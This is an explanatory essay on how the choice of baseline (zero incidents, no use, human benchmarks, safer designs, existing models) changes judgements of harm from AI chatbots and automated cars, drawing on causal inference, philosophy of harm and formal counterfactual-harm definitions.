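# Choosing a baseline for judging harm from AI systems

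## What a baseline is and which ones are in use

A baseline is the state of affairs someone compares an outcome with when they say an AI system did harm. Every claim of harm has one, though people often leave it unstated. The choice matters because the same outcome can count as a harm against one baseline and a benefit against another.

In an invented example, a hundred people ask a chatbot whether a dietary supplement works, and 20 of them end up with a false belief about it. If the standard is that nobody should end up with a false belief, that is 20 too many. If 25 of them would have ended up with the false belief without the chatbot, because they would have asked a friend or landed on a seller's website, the result is 5 fewer than there would have been. If the company could have released a safer version that left only 15 people with the false belief, the result is 5 too many. The chatbot's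 answers are the same in all three comparisons.

Medicine has long dealt with the problem of choosing a baseline. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a Substack essay by benmtappin, points out that a drug can look beneficial against a placebo but useless, or even harmful, against the treatment patients already get. The same drug gets different results because the two trials use different comparators, the conditions that researchers give to the control group.

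### Counting incidents

An incident is one occurrence of the outcome under study, such as one false belief or one crash with an injury. The count is the number of incidents. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts them (miles driven, user-weeks, or simply users), and the rate is the count divided by the exposure. To find out how many incidents a baseline implies, multiply:

expected incidents = baseline rate × exposure

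In the supplement case, the no-chatbot rate is 25 per 100 users and the exposure is 100 users, so the expected number is 25. "Expected" is a statistical term here for the number that the baseline rate predicts. It doesn't imply that anyone finds 25 acceptable.

A count of harms means very little without a measure of exposure, such as the number of people who used the system. If ten times as many people ask the chatbot about the supplement and the rate stays the same, 200 of them will end up with the false belief. A newspaper could then truthfully report a tenfold rise, although the product is no worse than before.

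Waymo's taxis, for example, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which would mean about 1,023 crashes over that distance. Waymo's own rate was 0.67 per million miles, or about 182 crashes, and the company publishes the difference, 841. The subtraction is valid only if "incident" means the same thing in both sets of data, and for minor crashes it doesn't. Operators of automated cars must report any contact that allegedly damages property, while most human crash data cover only collisions serious enough for a police report.

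The net effect is the rate with the system minus the rate without it, in the same population. For the supplement, it is 20% minus 25%, or minus 5 percentage points. Dividing the rates instead gives a very different impression when the outcome is rare. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, imagine an outcome that occurs in 3 people in a million with a treatment and 1 in a million without it. The treatment triples the risk, and the difference is 2 in a million. Calculating how many people a product affected requires the difference, which among 100 million users would come to 200 extra cases.

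### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Statisticians describe the comparison for a single person with two potential outcomes. Y1 is her outcome if she uses the chatbot, and Y0 is her outcome if she doesn't. The one that doesn't happen is called the counterfactual. A value of 1 means she ends up with the false belief, and 0 means she avoids it. If Y1 is 1 and Y0 is 0, the chatbot gave her a false belief she would otherwise have avoided. If Y1 is 0 and Y0 is 1, it prevented a false belief she would otherwise have had. If the two are equal, it made no difference to her, even if she ends up with the false belief either way.

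Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If she asked the chatbot, we can observe her Y1 but not her Y0. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". More data about her can't remove the problem, but an assumption sometimes can. Holland's example is a light switch. Most people who flick it on and then off will feel that they have seen both outcomes, because they assume that the room behaves the same from one minute to the next and that the first flick did nothing to change the result of the second. This is a poor assumption for beliefs, because someone who has read the chatbot's answer can't go back to not having read it.

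Holland's other solution is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on an individual. One group uses the system and another goes without it, preferably by random assignment. The first group's rate estimates what would happen if everyone used the system, and the second group's rate estimates what would happen if nobody did. The difference between them estimates the net effect.

The average effect of a treatment can be zero even when the treatment harms some people and helps others. Hernán and Robins give an imaginary table of 20 patients that shows both potential outcomes for each, with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant kills 6 patients who would otherwise have lived and saves 6 who would otherwise have died.

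The supplement figures are ambiguous in the same way. Perhaps all 20 people with the false belief would have had it anyway, and the chatbot caused no new false beliefs and prevented 5. Or perhaps none of them would have had it otherwise, and the chatbot misled all 20 and spared a different 25. Either way, 20 people have the false belief with the chatbot and 25 without it, a net effect of minus 5 points. The fraction harmed, meaning the share of users who had the bad outcome and would not have had it without the system, could be anything from 0 to 20%. Even a perfectly run randomised trial would not narrow that range by itself, because it measures the two totals but not how many people would have the false belief in both cases.

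### Five baselines

Five baselines are in common use.

| Baseline | Question it answers | In the supplement case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero incidents | Did anything bad happen? | 20 too many |
| No use of the system | Are users better or worse off than they would have been? | 5 fewer than 25 |
| A human doing the same task | Does the system do the job better than a person would? | Depends on how many a pharmacist, say, would leave with the false belief |
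| A feasible safer design | Could the maker have prevented some of this? | 5 more than 15 |
| The models already available | Does this system add to the risk that existing ones pose? | Depends on how other chatbots answer |

The zero-incident comparison needs no estimate of anything that didn't happen, which is much of its appeal. The other four all do.

Regulators worked out the no-use baseline long before chatbots existed. *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), defines a baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation. EPA warns its analysts that comparing the world with and without a rule is quite different from comparing it before and after the rule, since incomes, technology and habits change in the meantime anyway. Likewise, if false beliefs about a supplement were already spreading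 through social media when a chatbot came out, an analyst who compared beliefs before and after its release would blame the chatbot for the trend.

"No use" is also a vague baseline. The counterfactual conversation, the exchange or activity that a user would have had in place of this one, might be with a friend, a search engine, another chatbot or nobody. The figure of 25 in the supplement case stands for some mixture of these alternatives, and one would have to find out what people actually do to know the mixture. Hernán and Robins argue similarly that "the effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies the dose, the schedule and what the patient does instead. Formal definitions of harm in machine learning also specify the alternative. *Counterfactual harm (2022)* measures harm against a specified default action or policy, which need not be doing nothing, and *The Limits of Predicting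 Agents from Behaviour (2025)* includes the default decision in its definition of expected harm.

A human benchmark is a crash or error rate for people doing the same task under the system's conditions. It can differ from the no-use baseline. Someone who can't get a robotaxi might take a bus or stay at home, but a human benchmark holds the trip fixed and changes only the driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, therefore matches the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving. In the supplement example, a pharmacist might well do better than the chatbot, but that comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot to a user who would never have asked a pharmacist.

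The feasible safer design baseline is a version of the same product that its maker could have released and that would have done less harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health (2026)* reports an experiment close to this comparison. The researchers found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 on a scale of concerning behaviour. They copied the conversation up to that point, replaced the reply with a safer one in one copy, and let the same chatbot continue both. Its next reply was less concerning, on average, in the copy with the safer reply, which suggests that changing one message can alter the course of a conversation. The experiment scored the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users, so it does not give the equivalent of the 15 in the supplement case. It also does not establish that the maker had a way to produce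 the safer reply reliably.

The last baseline is the set of models that people can already use. The risk that a new system adds to what existing tools make possible is its marginal risk. Benchmarks that run many models through the same conversations provide some of the data needed to estimate it. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* compares ten models over 48,540 simulated conversations. *DelusionEval (2026)* compares scores for an original transcript with those for eighteen model configurations. On discouraging violence, the original scores 19.1 and the configurations score from 3.6 to 51.0, with twelve of them below the original. The original therefore does better than most of the alternatives but much worse than the best one. Because the comparison depends on the alternative chosen, "the models already available" needs to be defined as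 carefully as "no use", including which models are meant and how many people would have turned to each.

Leaving the baseline unstated can have legal consequences. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. As far as benmtappin could find, neither the Act nor its guidelines specifies whether "otherwise" means with no AI at all, with a different version of the same AI, or with the other sources a person might have consulted. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover.

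Analysts can reasonably report results against several baselines if they keep those results separate. EPA used more than one baseline in 2019 when it repealed a rule about which waters federal law protects, because it couldn't tell how far individual states would keep the old standard. Under its guidelines, analysts should use the same baseline for all the options they rank and never combine results from different baselines. For example, if a chatbot leads to five fewer cases of harm than no chatbot and five more than a safer version, the two figures don't cancel out to zero.

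Even careful pairwise comparisons of harm can form a loop when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments, in which B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Suppose, similarly, that three users try chatbots A, B and C. The first does best with A, then B, then C; the second with B, then C, then A; and the third with C, then A, then B. Moving everyone from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A leaves two of the three worse off, so counting the people harmed by each switch doesn't identify a best chatbot. Sawant and Stensrud propose ranking options by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes under each. Each option then has a single number, so the ranking can't loop, but it no longer tracks which individuals are worse off.

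### Three judgements that people run together

"The chatbot did harm" can mean that it harmed a particular person, that the product does more harm than good, or that its maker did wrong. Each can be true while the others are false.

Whether the chatbot harmed a particular person depends on her own Y1 and Y0. Most philosophical accounts of harm start with whether someone is worse off than she would have been, though philosophers disagree about whether that is all harm involves. Because her Y0 can't be observed, we have to judge from evidence about what she believed before, whom else she would have asked, and what the chatbot told her. Holland distinguishes finding the effects of a cause, which experiments do well, from finding the causes of an effect, which a lawsuit over one user's injury requires. An average from an experiment can inform the judgement in such a lawsuit but can't settle it.

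Net harm is measured by rates across a population, and the result in an individual case can be the opposite. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets (2024)* studies software that gives a human expert a short list of possible answers and makes them choose from it. Narrowing the options can raise experts' average accuracy, but a list that omits the right answer forces a mistake on an expert who would have been right alone. Using human predictions from two earlier studies, the paper finds a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm, so a designer who looks only at average accuracy may accept more of these forced mistakes.

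Whether the maker did wrong also depends on other things, such as what the company knew and what it could have done differently. Waymo says that comparing its crash statistics with those of human drivers is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It makes the claim that its cars are "safe enough" through a separate internal process before release. In the supplement case, the chatbot leaves 5 fewer people with a false belief than there would be without it, which counts in the product's favour. But if the company had the safer version ready and shipped the other one to save money, it is still responsible for 5 false beliefs.

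## When an outcome counts as harm

On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely held definition of harm in philosophy, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, developed a version of this account in the 1980s. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg, who reject the account, list Derek Parfit, Neil Feit and Justin Klocksiem among its supporters.

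Hanna (2015) defends the account in *Harm* and states it more exactly. An event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of the event. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest is the one most similar to what actually happened. For someone who asked a chatbot about a dietary supplement, the closest world without the chatbot contains whatever conversation she would have had instead. If her welfare depends only on whether she ends up with a false belief, the chatbot harmed her exactly when Y1 is 1 and Y0 is 0.

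Something can harm a person in one respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, and still benefit them overall. Life-saving surgery cuts a patient open but leaves her much better off. A chatbot that frightens a user into seeing a doctor in time could also do both.

The account also assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened. Adam Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. For example, if a chatbot user might just as well have asked a well-informed friend as an ill-informed one, and nothing about her settles which, then her Y0 may have no definite value. Hanna considers a similar worry about what people would freely have done, and suggests talking about what they would probably have done. Some acts are then only probably harmful.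 That is a much weaker conclusion about a single user, but the difference matters little when estimating a rate over thousands of users, because the rate can be estimated from the probabilities alone.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot whether a supplement works, and the chatbot falsely says it does. If he hadn't asked, he would have read the same claim on a forum an hour later and believed it. Apart from believing it an hour earlier, he is no worse off than he would have been, so the counterfactual account implies that the chatbot did not harm him. Yet the chatbot gave him the false belief, and the forum had no effect on him.

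Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In Ben Bradley's version, from "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Bradley argues that the heart attack obviously harmed Batman, even though he would have died at almost the same moment without it.

Klocksiem and Hanna reply that the heart attack was pro tanto harmful but not harmful overall. If Batman had known he was about to die either way, he would have had little reason to care which of the two killed him, unless one hurt more. Bradley grants that this has some force. Tom is in a similar position, since he would have gained nothing by avoiding the chatbot if he was going to read the forum anyway.

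The reply needs revising, though. Under Hanna's test for pro tanto harm, which he takes from Bradley's earlier work, an event must be bad in itself, bring about something bad, or prevent something good. A painless heart attack a moment before the cannonball arguably does none of these, because Batman was about to lose the rest of his life anyway. Hanna therefore adds that an event can also be pro tanto harmful if it belongs to a group of events that together pass the test. He borrows this idea from Feit, who argues that several events can harm someone together even when none of them does so alone. The heart attack and the cannonball pass the test together because Batman would have lived if neither had happened.

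Feit's idea matters when measuring the effects of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot and a forum spread the same false claim, and everyone who gets it from one would otherwise have got it from the other. Removing either one alone would help nobody, so each has a net effect of zero, but removing both would help everyone who got the claim. A net effect is a good guide to what would happen if one system disappeared, but it can miss harm that several sources cause together.

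A case from Alastair Norcross is harder for defenders of the counterfactual account. Knight loses his temper and chokes Phil, a philosopher. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. The account implies that the choking benefited Phil.

Hanna accepts this if Knight had so little control that choking Phil was the only way to stop himself doing worse. If Knight acted freely, Hanna instead compares Phil's situation with the closest world in which Knight does nothing of that type, where Knight's most basic intention determines the type. That intention was to hurt Phil, so in the comparison world Knight doesn't hurt him at all, and the choking is harmful again. On similar reasoning, a company couldn't defend a harmful chatbot by pointing out that it had nearly released a worse one. But it is less clear how to apply Hanna's test to a company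 that never intended to hurt anyone, because there is no harmful intention to determine the type of act.

Other philosophers doubt that repairs of this kind are enough. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a paper also titled *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the account's difficulties all arise because it does not allow for the assumptions about well-being that people bring to judgements of harm. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, attributes several of the problem cases to judging every act by the same criterion. He proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question the situation raises.

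### Failing to help

A chatbot can also leave people worse off by not helping them. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, since merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

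Hanna partly accepts the result, but he denies that the account turns every missed chance to help into a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where he never had the idea, and Robin has no Batmobile there either. But Batman had firmly intended to give Robin the golf clubs. Hanna thinks that the Joker harmed Robin, if only slightly, by preventing the gift. Since the Joker did so only by changing Batman's mind, the change of mind must have harmed Robin too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. Bradley himself observes that a falling boulder harms the person it hits just as much whether or not somebody pushed it.

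Klocksiem has more recently tried to separate the claim that there is a harm from the claim that someone has done harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this approach.

Whether a chatbot's refusal counts as harm can depend on which event we judge. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer Tom's question. If the event is the refusal, the alternative is presumably an answer, and a correct one would have left him better off. If the event is Tom's use of the chatbot, the alternative is what he would have done without it. Perhaps he would have asked a pharmacist, who would have told him the truth, but he gave up after the refusal. Then using the chatbot left him worse off. If he would have asked nobody, using it left him no better or worse off. The no-use baseline therefore counts an unhelpful chatbot as harmful only when it displaces better help, which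 seems about right.

The account implies that good help harms someone who would otherwise have received better help. In Johansson and Risberg's example, Batman has two sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one. He would otherwise have given Robin the better set, so on this account his present harmed Robin, even though Robin is much happier for having it. Likewise, a sound but incomplete answer from a chatbot would harm Tom if a friend would otherwise have given him a complete one.

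One response is to treat harm as always relative to a stated alternative, as Northcott proposes in *Harm and Causation*. The chatbot's answer then harms Tom compared with the friend's answer and benefits him compared with no answer. Norcross also thinks that the alternative varies, and that the context of the conversation selects it. He concludes that judgements of harm make no distinctive contribution to our reasons for acting. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. At least for measurement, this relativity is not a problem as long as people state the alternative.

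The account also needs a rule about what stays the same when the event is removed. Johansson and Risberg describe an all-knowing being who believes that Robin is in pain, and who would have lacked that belief only if Robin had not been in pain. Robin would have been better off had the belief not formed, so the account seems to count the belief as a harm to him. A realistic equivalent is a chatbot that displays a helpline number whenever a user sounds desperate. Users who see the number are probably worse off than those who don't, but the number didn't make them desperate. The right comparison removes the number and keeps the user's earlier state of mind the same.

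### Comparing with the past, or with nothing

The main alternative to the counterfactual account is the causal account, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a bad state. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, note that it appears well equipped to handle the counterfactual account's most serious problems. In Tom's case, for example, the chatbot did cause the false belief, whatever the forum would have done. But supporters of the causal account disagree about which states are bad, and each answer has its own problems.

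On one version, a bad state is one in which the person is worse off than before. Johansson and Risberg object with the case of a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up exactly as unwell as he was when she gave it to him, so he is no worse off than before, yet she clearly harmed him. A chatbot could similarly harm a grieving user who would have recovered by seeing friends but talks to the chatbot instead and stays just as sad. This version also uses the before-and-after comparison that EPA tells its analysts to avoid. It still has adherents, and *What it means for an event to harm* develops a causal account with a historical baseline.

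Other versions treat some states as bad in themselves. Elizabeth Harman's list includes pain, discomfort, disease, disability and death. Death has to be listed specifically because, on most views, being dead is not a bad state to be in, and a theory that counted painless killing as harmless would be untenable. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms her, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state. They add that these accounts rely on the word "causes" without explaining it, and that the usual explanation of causation reintroduces counterfactuals.

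Matthew Hanser defines harm without appealing to causation. On his account, someone suffers a harm when she loses some quantity of a basic good or is prevented from gaining it. Richens and colleagues reply that this describes what it is to suffer harm but doesn't identify what caused it, so the account can't distinguish patients who die of a disease from patients whose treatment kills them.

Daniel Immerman has proposed a "worse than nothing" account of harm, in which the baseline is the agent doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that it fails when an agent does several things at once. A chatbot's reply often does this, for example by comforting a user while misinforming her.

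In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg hold that to harm someone is to adversely affect their well-being. They don't analyze "adversely affect" further, which helps them with difficult cases because they can consult intuition about each one. But this also means that a statistician can't use their view to calculate harm as the difference between two outcomes. Bradley thinks that moral theory should stop using the notion of harm. Feit would keep the counterfactual account and give harm a smaller role in moral theory, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this doesn't work either.

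### Making the default action an input

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They begin with a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculates each variable from its causes and some random factors. To find what would have happened to a particular person under a different action, they keep her random factors the same, change the action, and solve the equations again. This deals with the helpline example, because changing the message can't alter anything that came before it.

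The analyst has to supply a default action for comparison. If a is the action taken, y the outcome that followed, ā the default action and U the person's utility (a number for how well off she is), then in the simplest case the harm is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(Yā = y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have led to. P is the probability of y\* for this user, given what actually happened to her. The last term is how much better y\* would have been, or zero if y\* would have been worse. So if another user would have been worse off under the default, that doesn't cancel this user's harm.

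Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. A trial that recorded only survival would find no difference between the treatments.

| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
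|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |

Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills the allergic 20%. Assuming they are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated, half of them would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, which is the benefit minus the harm: 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that expected utility can always be split up in this way.

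Someone who maximises average outcomes will be indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer treatment 1, and they capture this by subtracting a penalty for harm from the utility. They tried this on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on data from randomised trials. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the treatment effect. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, and a trial can't check those assumptions.

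A penalty for harm differs from a general aversion to bad outcomes. In an invented case, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that is averse to risk never makes the trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm makes the trade.

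Setting a default helps decide when an omission counts as harm. If Batman owes Robin nothing, the default is that Batman keeps his golf clubs, so keeping them does Robin no harm. If Robin had already paid a shop for the clubs, the default would be that the shop hands them over, and a clerk who kept them would harm him. A doctor who leaves a patient untreated, against clinical guidelines, harms the patient because the guidelines set the default. A passer-by has no such duty, so the default is to do nothing, and leaving the patient untreated does no harm. The default depends on a judgement about what was owed or expected, and the formula then measures harm against it.

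To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues let the analyst ignore some of the routes by which an action affects an outcome. In Tom's case, the analyst would assume that he still leaves the forum unread, as he actually did, and ask what would have happened without the chatbot's answer. Tom would then have avoided the false belief, so the answer did "direct" harm. Its total harm, which counts every route, is still zero.

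The analyst again chooses which of the two numbers to use. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories that have identical equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking two. In the other, she shoots Bob painlessly to stop someone from torturing him to death. People tend to think that she harmed Bob in the theft but not in the shooting. Because the equations are the same, no formula based only on them can match both judgments.

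### Adding a default utility and a richer notion of cause

One of the authors of a rival definition began working on harm after hearing a talk by Richens. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome is bad enough to count. On their definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

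- the outcome is worse for the person than the default utility; and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative wouldn't actually have led to something worse.

Beckers and colleagues use a broader test for causation than the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the event. They allow the analyst to hold other facts at their actual values while changing the event. In Tom's case, the chatbot misled him, so he didn't go to the forum, which would have given him the same false belief. He would have had that belief even without the chatbot's answer, so under the but-for test the answer is not a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that the forum didn't mislead him, then without the chatbot's answer he would not have had the false belief. The answer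 therefore caused it under the broader test. If the default is that Tom has no false belief, the chatbot harmed him.

The default utility can vary with what people can expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

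The set of alternatives matters as much as the default. In one of their examples, an automated car detects that it will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its maker has assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert Bob, the driver, and steers into a safety fence instead. Bob has a minor injury, but hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. If the only options are to hit the fence or do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have steered around the stationary car if he had been alerted. If he is right and an alert is one of the options, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the maker disagree about which alternatives belong in the model, much as people disagree about which safer chatbot a company could have released.

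Each side has counterexamples to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, prescribing the drug did no harm, because an action can't be worse than itself. Richens and colleagues reply that calling an action the default doesn't imply that it is harmless, only that other actions are compared with it, and that the harm shows up if "no treatment" is the default instead. Beckers and colleagues also object that analysts who can choose which causal routes to ignore have too much freedom to get the answer they want.

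Richens and colleagues reply that the richer test of causation finds too many harms. In their example, a soldier is drowning while his officer watches. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer's inaction counts as a harmful cause. Holding a fact fixed in this way gives a dubious answer here, though it gives a plausible one about Tom. In a quantitative version of their theory, Beckers and colleagues also find harm in treatment 1, because some patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2.

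The choice of definition can greatly change a count of harms. In the supplement example, suppose that the chatbot's answers misled all 20 people who have a false belief. If the default is having no false belief, and an accurate answer is one of the alternatives, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the chatbot harmed all 20, even those whom a forum would have misled anyway. This definition may suit an investigation of how a particular person came to believe something. It is less useful for deciding whether people would be better off without the product, because the resulting count includes people who would have been no better off.

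### How many users a system could have harmed

Under the counterfactual account, simple arithmetic sets limits on the fraction harmed. For the supplement, let p1 be the 20% rate of false belief with the chatbot and p0 the 25% rate without it. Every user belongs to one of four groups:

| | False belief without the chatbot | No false belief without it |
|---|---|---|
| **False belief with the chatbot** | s (same either way) | h (harmed) |
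| **No false belief with it** | b (benefited) | n (no false belief either way) |

The letters stand for shares of all users, so they add up to 1. The rates are sums of these shares:

p1 = h + s

p0 = b + s

A randomised trial doesn't reveal h itself, but p1 and p0 limit it. Everyone in the harmed group has the false belief with the chatbot, so h can't exceed p1. They would all have avoided it without the chatbot, so h can't exceed 1 − p0 either. For the lower limit, rewrite the first equation as h = p1 − s. Since s can't exceed p0, h must be at least p1 − p0, and it can't be negative. Therefore:

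max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ h ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

With p1 = 0.20 and p0 = 0.25, the fraction harmed lies between 0 and 0.20. The table shows three ways 100 users could produce these rates.

| Users per 100 | Greatest overlap | Independent outcomes | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief because of the chatbot | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Chatbot prevented a false belief | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| False belief either way | 20 | 5 | 0 |
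| No false belief either way | 75 | 60 | 55 |

The net effect is 5 fewer false beliefs in every column. In the last column, the chatbot caused every false belief its users have, so a system can have a net benefit even if it caused every bad outcome observed.

The middle column is based on the assumption that whether someone would believe the claim with the chatbot is independent of whether she would believe it without. Then h is p1 × (1 − p0), or 0.15. Richens and colleagues note that clinical researchers often make this assumption when they treat harms as risks. It is probably wrong for false beliefs, since a credulous person may well believe whichever source she consults. If so, more of the 20 people with false beliefs would have believed the claim anyway, and the chatbot caused fewer than 15 of those beliefs.

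The same formula applies to treatments 1 and 2. Because 20% of treated patients die, compared with 50% of untreated patients, the fraction harmed must be between 0 and 0.20. Treatment 1 is at the bottom of that range and treatment 2 is in the middle. Treatment 2 would be at the top if everyone allergic to it would have recovered without it.

The limits are much more informative when a system raises the rate of a rare outcome. In Hernán and Robins's example, where a treatment raises the rate from 1 to 3 in a million, the fraction harmed is between 2 and 3 in a million, so the treatment caused at least two thirds of the cases among the people who received it. The "probability of necessity" (Tian and Pearl 2000) is the chance that someone who had the treatment and the outcome would have avoided the outcome without the treatment. It is between two thirds and 1 in this example, whereas the supplement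 trial can't narrow it beyond the full range of 0 to 1.

Splitting users into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half the users take prescription medicines. They ask the chatbot harder questions, but they also have a pharmacist they could ask. In this group, 30% end up with the false belief if they use the chatbot and 10% if they don't. In the other half, the figures are 10% and 40%. The overall rates are still 20% and 25%. But in the first group the chatbot must have harmed at least 20% of users, which is 10% of all users. The fraction harmed is now between 0.10 and 0.20, so the chatbot caused at least half of its users' false beliefs, even though it reduces the number overall. The groups have to be based on something that was true of people before they used the chatbot, because otherwise using it could affect which group they are in.

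Knowing how a system works can narrow the range further. Treatment 1's harm is zero only because Richens and colleagues assume that it has no effect on the patients it fails to cure. The equivalent for a chatbot would be evidence that its wrong answers convince only people who would have formed the same belief without it.

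## What a comparison with zero incidents shows and hides

Calculating the limits on the fraction harmed requires two rates, one with the system and one without it. Much of what companies and researchers publish about chatbots gives only the first. Readers then tend to compare that rate with zero, which requires no estimate.

The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. A decision is a choice among the available options.
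2. A world without the harm is usually not one of them.
3. Ranking the options means comparing them with one another.

The distance between one option and zero therefore doesn't show which option to choose. In the supplement case, 20 people in 100 are left with a false belief if the company keeps the chatbot, 25 if it withdraws it, and 15 if it releases the safer version. Measuring all three from zero would still rank them correctly, because subtracting zero from each doesn't change their order. It would be a mistake to measure only the chatbot, find 20 false beliefs, and conclude that the company should withdraw it.

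Withdrawing the chatbot would reduce the number of false beliefs involving it from 20 to 0, while the number of people with a false belief would rise from 20 to 25. A company can nearly always reach zero incidents with its own system by switching it off, but that doesn't mean its former users are better off.

The economist Demsetz (1969) gave this mistake its usual name in *Information and Efficiency*. He criticised economists who took what he called the nirvana approach, comparing an imperfect institution with "an ideal norm" rather than with other real institutions. He thought this approach was especially prone to three fallacies, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023): "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different".

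All three errors appear in arguments about chatbots. The first is to assume that whatever users would do without the chatbot must be better for them. The second is to ignore what would be lost by removing the harm. A chatbot that refused every question about supplements would mislead nobody, but it would also stop helping the people it now answers correctly. The third is to assume that users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, when most of them might never have done so.

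Demsetz's advice is hard to follow consistently. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) points out that Demsetz claimed to compare institutions in an essay on property rights two years earlier, but analysed only one. Cole calls the essay a perfect example of the nirvana approach. A chatbot's defenders can make the same mistake by comparing the chatbot's intended behaviour with the actual behaviour of friends and search engines.

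### Counts that rise while the rate falls

Incident counts rise with use, so a product can move further from zero incidents even as it gets safer. Sam Altman said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). If the rate of some bad outcome had halved over that period, the count would still have quadrupled. Crash counts for automated cars can likewise rise because the cars drive more miles.

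World suicide statistics are a real example of a count rising while the rate falls. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's estimates of 703,000 deaths in 2019 and 727,000 in 2021. Over the same period the age-standardised rate, which removes the effect of changes in the population's age mix, fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000. Annual deaths rose by 24,000 because the population had grown and its age mix had changed, even though the risk at a given age had fallen slightly on average.

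### Outcomes that follow use by coincidence

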